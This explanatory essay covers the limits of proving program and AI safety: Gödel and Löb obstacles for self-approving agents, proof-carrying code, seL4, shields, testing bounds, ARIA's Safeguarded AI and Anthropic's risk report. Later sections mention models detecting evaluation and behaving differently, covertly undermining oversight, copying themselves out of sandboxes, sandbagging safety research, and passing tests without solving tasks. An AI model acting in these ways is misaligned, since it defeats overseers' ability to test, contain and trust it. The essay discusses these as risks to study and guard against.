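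A stronger theory can prove what ZFC can't. If we add the axiom "ZFC is consistent", the safety of the contradiction-searching program follows immediately. It also follows from the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the sets below it form a model of ZFC. But every consistent extension of ZFC whose axioms a program can list has its own unprovable cases. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine whose behavior ZFC can't settle even with an added axiom about much larger infinite sizes. We could also add the safety claim itself as an axiom, but that wouldn't give anyone a reason to believe it.

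Anyone who relies on ZFC proofs must already assume that ZFC is consistent. Suppose ZFC proves that some ordinary program never does X. If the program did X, the record of its run would contradict the proof, so if ZFC is consistent, the claim is true. If ZFC were inconsistent, it would "prove" every program safe. A regulator who accepts such proofs therefore has no good reason to fear the program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC.

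### Natural examples

Mathematicians have found independent statements that don't mention proofs or programs, but the best-known ones are independent of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which is much weaker than ZFC. One concerns a sequence that Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944. It starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The next term comes from replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1, the term after that from replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. Starting from 4, which is 2², this gives 26, 41, 60, 83 and then much larger numbers. Goodstein proved that the sequence reaches 0 from any starting number, but from 4 this takes more than 10^121,000,000 steps.

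The proof replaces the changing base with an infinite ordinal. Changing the base then has no effect, each subtraction makes the ordinal smaller, and ordinals can't decrease forever. ZFC can express this argument, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic can't prove the theorem.

Paris and Leo Harrington had found a similar example in 1977 by strengthening the finite version of Ramsey's theorem, which guarantees a subset of any chosen size, rather than an infinite one, in a long enough list of whole numbers. They added the requirement that the subset have at least as many members as its smallest number. For example, {3, 7, 20} qualifies, but {5, 9, 12} doesn't because it has only three members and its smallest number is 5. The strengthened theorem can be proved in ZFC but not in Peano arithmetic.

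A program that computes Goodstein's sequence until it reaches 0 always stops, but a verifier limited to Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it does. A stronger theory can. Examples that ZFC cannot prove are more contrived. Friedman has spent decades looking for natural ones, and the statement behind the 7,910-state machine came from that search.

Nobody seems to have found a safety property of a working system that is independent of ZFC. This would make sense if engineers usually have some reason to think their program works, since that reason is often the outline of a proof. Without such a reason, it can be very hard to determine whether even a short program halts. The six-state Turing machine Antihydra starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It halts if there have ever been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers come up about equally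 often, it will almost certainly run forever, but proving this means solving a problem like the Collatz conjecture, as BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains.

Antihydra's behaviour is unproved, but nobody has shown that it is independent, so ordinary mathematics may still settle the question. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson also announced a 5,372-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, is false. A proof of the hypothesis would therefore also prove that this machine runs forever.

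Independence also requires a run with no time limit. A computer that ran the contradiction-searching program for a billion years, checking 10^18 strings per second, would finish checking only the strings of up to 14 characters, which are too short to contain a derivation of 0 = 1 from the axioms. For longer searches, Pavel Pudlák proved in 1986 that ZFC has a proof, of length polynomial in n, that no derivation of a contradiction has n or fewer symbols. So even in this example, ZFC can prove the system safe for as long as anyone could run it.

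### Löb's theorem

Gödel's second theorem causes a different problem for a system that must decide whether to trust another system's proofs. Martin Löb proved the relevant generalization in 1955. Let T be a theory that a program can list and that includes basic arithmetic. If T proves the statement "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove such a statement only if it also proves P, even though the statement means only that a proof of P in T would be reliable. When P is "0 = 1", it follows that a consistent T can't prove its own consistency.

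*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives a short derivation. It assumes that T proves "if T proves P, then P" and uses a self-referential sentence L, which means "if T proves L, then P".

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then P". T also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. Together these give a proof of P in T.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
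3. With the assumption, T therefore proves "if T proves L, then P". This sentence is L, so T proves L.
4. By step 1, T proves P.

The derivation needs only a few properties of proof, and Ahrenbach points out that standard logics of knowledge and belief have them too. The most common logic of knowledge also has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. With this axiom, an agent that can form sentences like L knows every sentence, including the false ones. Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

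Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Suppose two copies of a program play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each cooperates if it finds a proof in T that the other will. Let P be "both cooperate". If T proves P, both programs find a proof and cooperate, so P is true. T can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem T proves P, and both programs do cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extends this result to programs that can search only through proofs of limited length, so the theorem also affects agents with limited computing power.

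### Approving a successor

*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that standard theories of rational agents place the agent outside its environment, so it has little need to reason about itself. But an agent that can rewrite its own code or build a replacement has to reason about itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the resulting problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Tiling agents build agents similar to themselves, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

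Suppose agent A controls a dam and opens a gate only if it has proved in T that doing so will never flood the town. It considers handing control to B, which follows the same rule but finds proofs much faster. A can't work out in advance what B will do, because B will find proofs that A would miss. To approve B, A must therefore prove in T that every action T proves safe is in fact safe.

By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular action only if it already proves that action safe. For example, A can prove that opening every gate during a storm is unsafe. To be sure that B won't do this, A must show that T contains no proof that opening them is safe. But that would show that T is consistent, which T can't do. A must therefore reject B, even though B reasons exactly as A does. For the same reason, A can't prove that its own decisions tomorrow will be safe.

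*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) shows that A can still get stuck even if it may act on a proof that "T proves this action safe", as well as on a proof that the action is safe. A might prove that an action is either safe or provably safe, without being able to prove which. A proof of either one would permit the action, but A has neither proof, so it can't act.

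### Weaker successors and checked actions

A can approve B if B uses a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that T₀ is consistent, let T₂ be T₁ plus the axiom that T₁ is consistent, and so on. A finite run could refute the claim "This will never flood the town", so a proof of it is reliable if the theory used is consistent. An agent that uses T₅ can therefore approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. After five handovers, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve a successor.

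Starting from a higher-numbered theory makes the chain longer. T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ takes hardly more space to describe than T₅, and a system that started there and replaced itself every day would take more than 2,700 years to reach the end of the chain. The chain still has to end, because no program can list an endless sequence of consistent theories that each prove the next one consistent. The approach also rules out exact copies, since every successor must use a weaker theory than its predecessor. This loss of strength would probably not matter for controlling a dam.

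Alternatively, A can keep control of the final decision. B proposes each action with a proof in T that it is safe, and the action goes ahead only after A has checked the proof. A then needs no general claim about T, because it has a proof for this particular action. The self-modifying system in the previous section worked the same way, installing only updates whose proofs passed a fixed checker. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a slow A can supervise a fast B. But A has to stay in place, and B can't take any action without a proof, even in an emergency.

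The obstacle returns if someone wants to replace the checker. T may be able to prove that a new checker accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, but not that everything the new checker accepts is true. A could approve the replacement anyway because it follows the same rule. A could then approve exact copies of itself, but without a proof that the outcome is safe. Approving replacements on this basis would also prevent later versions from adopting a better theory.

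### Probability instead of proof

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove, but an agent may not need proof. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that this limit doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can approve a successor if it thinks the successor's calculations are very likely to be right.

Giving up proof may be a smaller loss than it seems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent's proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities, such as the probability that its observations and memory are accurate. For example, a proof that the town will stay dry is no more reliable than the sensor that measures the water level.

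The agent still needs a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about its own future calculations. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed one in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor is a program that gives every mathematical sentence a probability and revises these probabilities each day. The probabilities are like prices in a betting market, where a ticket for a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence turns out to be a theorem. By definition, no trader using a strategy that a fast program can compute makes unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited amount.

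For example, suppose the market keeps pricing claims of the form "the 10^n-th digit of π is 7" at 30 cents. If about one in ten of these claims is true, a trader can keep selling tickets at a profit, so the price has to fall toward 10 cents long before anyone calculates the digits.

The condition implies that a logical inductor that learns the theorems of ZFC will eventually assign high probability to the contradiction-searching program behaving for far longer than the inductor has been running. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor assigns a probability close to 1 on day n to the claim that ZFC has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols, provided n is large enough. If ZFC is sound for arithmetic, the inductor's probability that the program will behave forever converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

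Logical inductors also trust their own future beliefs. Roughly, a logical inductor's current probability for a sentence, conditional on its later probability being above 90%, is at least about 90%. A system that uses only proofs can't have this general trust in its own conclusions. However, these guarantees hold only in the limit, with no useful bound on how many days they take, and the known algorithm is far too slow to run in practice.

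An agent may trust its future beliefs without trusting its future decisions. Demski and colleagues give conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to change its own decision rule. They study versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making any observations. Their result assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real agent does.

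*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines an agent that doesn't know perfectly which action its future version will find best. If the resulting error is at most ε, it makes self-modification look better by at most ε. An agent that learns could therefore come to keep its decision rule unchanged, but only if the error shrinks to zero across all the modifications it might consider.

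## Which guarantees remain available, and at what cost?

Undecidability rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but engineers rarely need one. They can choose to write only programs whose properties they can prove. If nobody can analyse a component, such as a large trained network, engineers can surround it with a simpler one that they can analyse. They can also limit its inputs and running time, or test it and accept some uncertainty.

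### Writing the program with its proof

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe. Their first examples were packet filters, small programs that users load into an operating system's core to select network traffic. A faulty filter could crash the machine, so the system has a safety policy, for instance that a filter may read only the current packet.

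Consider a filter that starts with i = 0. As long as i is less than the packet's length n, it reads byte i and adds 1 to i. The supplier attaches an invariant, a claim that stays true throughout the loop. Here the claim is that i is never negative. The operating system then checks three things:

- The claim is true at the start, because i is 0.
- Each pass keeps it true, because adding 1 can't make i negative.
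- Whenever the filter reads byte i, the claim and the test that i is less than n together place that byte inside the packet.

So the filter is safe for packets of every length. No program can find a suitable invariant for every safe loop, but here the supplier has to find it, and checking it is easy. If somebody alters the filter later, the system rejects it unless the proof is still valid for it, in which case the altered filter also obeys the policy. In terms of the trilemma, the check is sound and fast but incomplete, since it rejects safe filters that arrive without a proof.

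The seL4 project shows how much work this takes for a larger program. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs out of each other's memory. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C with 200,000 lines of proof, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. People wrote the proof and a computer checked it, but nobody on the team could keep the whole proof in mind. The project took about 25 person-years. About twelve went into verifying the kernel itself, and most of the rest went into tools and proof libraries. At the same rate, a million lines of code would take about 2,900 person-years.

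Later projects appear to have taken less work. *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) reproduces a table from a research paper in which seL4 has 20 lines of proof per line of code and five other systems have between 5 and 15. The post calls such comparisons misleading. One reason for caution is that the ratio doesn't reflect how much each proof establishes. Showing that a kernel never reads outside its memory takes much less work than showing that it does everything its specification requires.

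The proof in *seL4* also assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. The group later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, which removed the assumption about the compiler.

Experience suggests that such proofs are worth having. The seL4 paper cites a study of C compilers that used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which the study found no wrong output code. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, points to a US defence research programme in which testers repeatedly tried to break into real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. The verified components, including seL4, withstood these attacks.

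### A shield around a learned policy

A trained network doesn't come with an invariant, and nobody knows how to find one for a large network. Shielding, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning in 2017, doesn't require analysing the network. A small separate program, the shield, checks each action the network outputs and replaces any that could lead to a forbidden state.

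Suppose a robot moves on a grid of eight cells. The top row is a river bank and the bottom row is a stream. On the bank, the robot can stay, move left or right, or step down into the stream. In the stream, the current carries it one cell right each step, toward a waterfall in the last cell. The robot can climb out only by a ramp in the first column.

The shield must block more than the moves that lead directly to the waterfall. So before the robot starts, we take all the cells except the waterfall and remove any cell from which no action is sure to keep the robot in the remaining cells. We repeat this until nothing changes.

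| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Stream | safe (ramp) | removed second | removed first | waterfall |

We first remove the third stream cell from the set of safe cells, because the current carries the robot from there over the waterfall. We then remove the second, because it leads only to the third. We keep the first, because the robot can still climb out. The shield therefore blocks stepping into the stream from columns 2, 3 and 4, and it blocks drifting onward from column 1. If the robot starts in a safe cell, every action that the shield allows leaves it in a safe cell, so it never reaches the waterfall, whatever action the network outputs. This also holds during training, when the network is still selecting actions at random.

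As Yang, Littman and Carbin showed, no learner can guarantee from a fixed amount of data that it will never enter a bad state. A shield can guarantee this because its designer supplies a list of the possible transitions, though not necessarily their probabilities. If the list is wrong, the guarantee is lost. For example, if the bank in column 3 can crumble and drop the robot into the stream, and the designer didn't know this, the robot may go over the waterfall even though the shield never allowed a forbidden action.

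The number of possible states also limits shielding. A robot and four other moving vehicles on a grid of 100 cells have 10^10 possible arrangements, and with nine other vehicles there are 10^20. Designers then have to merge many arrangements into a single state, and to stay safe they must treat that state as dangerous if any arrangement in it is. As a result, the shield also blocks some harmless actions.

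### Limiting time and input size

If a system has few enough possible inputs, testing all of them can amount to a proof. A controller that reads two sensors, each with 256 possible values, has 65,536 possible inputs. At a million inputs per second, a computer can test them all in less than a tenth of a second. Four sensors would take about 72 minutes, and eight would take about 585,000 years. This works only if the controller has no memory of earlier inputs, since otherwise the tests would have to cover every state of the memory too.

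Limits on running time also make programs easier to check. The Linux kernel applies such a limit to eBPF programs, the modern successors of packet filters. Before the kernel loads a program, a checker follows the paths the program could take and rejects it if this means examining more than a million instructions. Some rejected programs are safe, and their authors have to rewrite them so that the checker can handle them.

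As with systems that halt by design, the limit itself can cause harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them in a worse state than before, whereas a calculation that runs out of time only fails to produce an answer. The designer has to ensure that the system can stop safely at any point where it might stop.

### What three million tests can show

When no proof is available, developers can test the system. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of inputs, and they test it on n independent inputs from the distribution it will face in use. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is 3/n or more, this is at most e^(−3), or just under 5%. So after n trials without a failure, they can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they need about three million trials without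 a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

This bound doesn't grow with the size of the network, unlike the bounds for independent examples in an earlier section. Those bounds have to cover a learner that uses the examples to choose a rule, but here the system is fixed before the trials begin. If the developers retrain the system after a failure, they have to start counting again.

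A program that answers in a millisecond can run three million trials in 50 minutes. For an agent whose tasks take an hour each, the same number would take about 340 years of running time, though 10,000 copies could finish in under two weeks. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take a thousand times as many trials. Even one failure in a million may be too many, because a system used a billion times a day would then fail a thousand times a day.

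The hardest condition to meet is that the inputs come from the right distribution. Attackers choose inputs that rarely occur by chance, so a bound on the average failure rate gives little protection against them. In Yao's example, a policy misbehaves only on inputs that depend on a secret key, so it would pass any feasible number of random tests. A model that can detect when it is being tested causes a similar problem, because it may behave differently in use.

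### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs for advanced AI because a proof covers inputs that nobody has tested, including those an attacker would choose. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification. For an AI that operates a dam, the proof might establish that the chance of flooding the town downstream in any year is below one in 100,000, given a model of the rainfall, the river and the gates.

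Such a proof can be a certificate, for example a function that assigns a number to every state of the dam. If the starting states get numbers below 1, the flooded states get numbers above 1, and the controller allows no step from below 1 to above it, then the town never floods in the model. Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking it is much easier. Ammann proposes training neural networks to serve as certificates and checking them with a small trusted program, so that nobody has to trust the AI that found them.

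The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes another approach. An automated method extracted the algorithm from a network that had learned to add, and wrote it as Python code. The researchers then proved, in a language called Dafny, that the code correctly adds numbers of any length. This avoids the problem of length generalization, provided people run the extracted code instead of the network. The speaker calls this a toy example, but uses it to argue that AGI, meaning AI as capable as people in all areas, should, like drugs, be illegal without quantitative safety bounds.

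The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest test of these ideas described here. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could be useful in critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The organizers hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's proofs.

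The plan has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the director, explains why the programme cancelled the competition for a team to develop specialised AI. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and ordinary models would probably soon have most of the necessary skills. The programme moved the £18 million to its software tools. It later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems too, and now concentrates on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

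Ammann, who has since taken over as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by making verified software much cheaper. It is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that it is still offering money for cybersecurity work.

### Models of the physical world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs can't give strong guarantees about what an AI does in the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for deriving such guarantees. Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to collect. Dickson adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades, and he is puzzled that advocates of formal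 verification mostly dismiss them.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection about biology. Proving that an AI's output can't harm people biologically would require a model of how the human body responds to it, which the speaker estimates would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of our RNA does, and they recently found some in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles for unknown reasons. The speaker favours using AI to write verified software but doesn't think this can replace work on AI safety, partly because developers who limited themselves to it would lose out to those building general AI.

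In a reply to *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Steve Omohundro agrees with most of its specific points but draws a different conclusion. He expects much more powerful adversaries and much better AI mathematicians over the next decade, so the small role of formal methods in the past may be a poor guide to their future role. This answers the objection that proofs take too much work, but it doesn't explain where the missing biological knowledge would come from.

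A better reply is that a model can be incomplete and still support a guarantee. Engineers can keep a dam from overflowing without predicting the weather if they have an upper limit on how fast water can flow in and a controller that is safe for every inflow up to that limit. The shield likewise needed only a list of possible transitions. Under Ammann's programme, monitors would also compare observations with the model while the system runs, so that people learn when the model has stopped fitting. But this approach requires a limit that is both reliable and low enough to be useful. For dams, engineers can draw on records and physical laws to set one. For the effects of an unfamiliar molecule on the body, a cautious model would have to allow for almost anything, so the AI could do almost nothing.

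Dickson's objection is therefore strong for open-ended activity in the world and weak for software, whose rules people wrote down when they built it. ARIA attributes its move to cybersecurity to the speed of AI progress, but the move also takes the programme to an area where the objection matters least. Chip designers have long divided their work in a similar way, proving small parts of a design correct and running random tests on the whole.

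### What stronger AI provers change

Finding a long proof used to take experts years. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

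Most of seL4's 25 person-years went into proofs and the tools for writing them, which AI can now take over. Companies are trying to sell this work as a service. The London start-up Sequent, for example, has raised $2.2 million for a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). Proofs also help in training AI to program, as Dalrymple points out. A model can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the problem, but this is much harder when a proof checker has to verify that the code works in all cases.

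A program can still satisfy a bad specification. Suppose we require a sorting program to return a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof is very short. We also have to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input. That omission is easy to see, but the specification for a file system or a payment network may run to thousands of lines, and an omission there can go unnoticed for years. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to inspect carefully.

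The Riemann hypothesis doesn't have this problem, because it takes one line to state and mathematicians have agreed on what it means since 1859. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it would mean for a general-purpose assistant to do no harm. An AI could help draft one and search for strange cases that satisfy the draft, such as the empty list, but somebody would still have to judge whether each case is acceptable.

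A better prover also cannot prove a false claim. If some input makes a language model give dangerous instructions, the prover cannot rule such inputs out and can at most find one. Finding one would help the developers, but it would equally help an attacker with a copy of the model.

### What current safety cases rest on

Developers of the most capable models don't offer proofs that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of 15 July, supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight claims, each backed by tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on.

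Much of the rest depends on this claim because, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, several later arguments treat the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that there is little of it. This is reasonable only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment. If the testers recognize only one failure in ten, the earlier bound of 3/n for n trials without a recognized failure becomes 30/n. If they don't know what share they would recognize, the trials give no bound. The report lists among its limitations that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and might realize more often that they are being evaluated.

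The evaluation group METR examined this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report much too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but made no redactions.

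The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable. In November, METR reviewed another part of the report, on the risks of AI that automates AI research, with much more access to internal data than before. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

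Proofs could replace some of this evidence. One danger Anthropic considers is that a model copies itself to computers outside the company's control. The sandboxes that should prevent this are ordinary software, so a proof like seL4's could cover them. Another danger is that a model asked to do safety research quietly does it badly. No sandbox prevents that, and proving that it isn't happening would first require specifying how good the research should have been.
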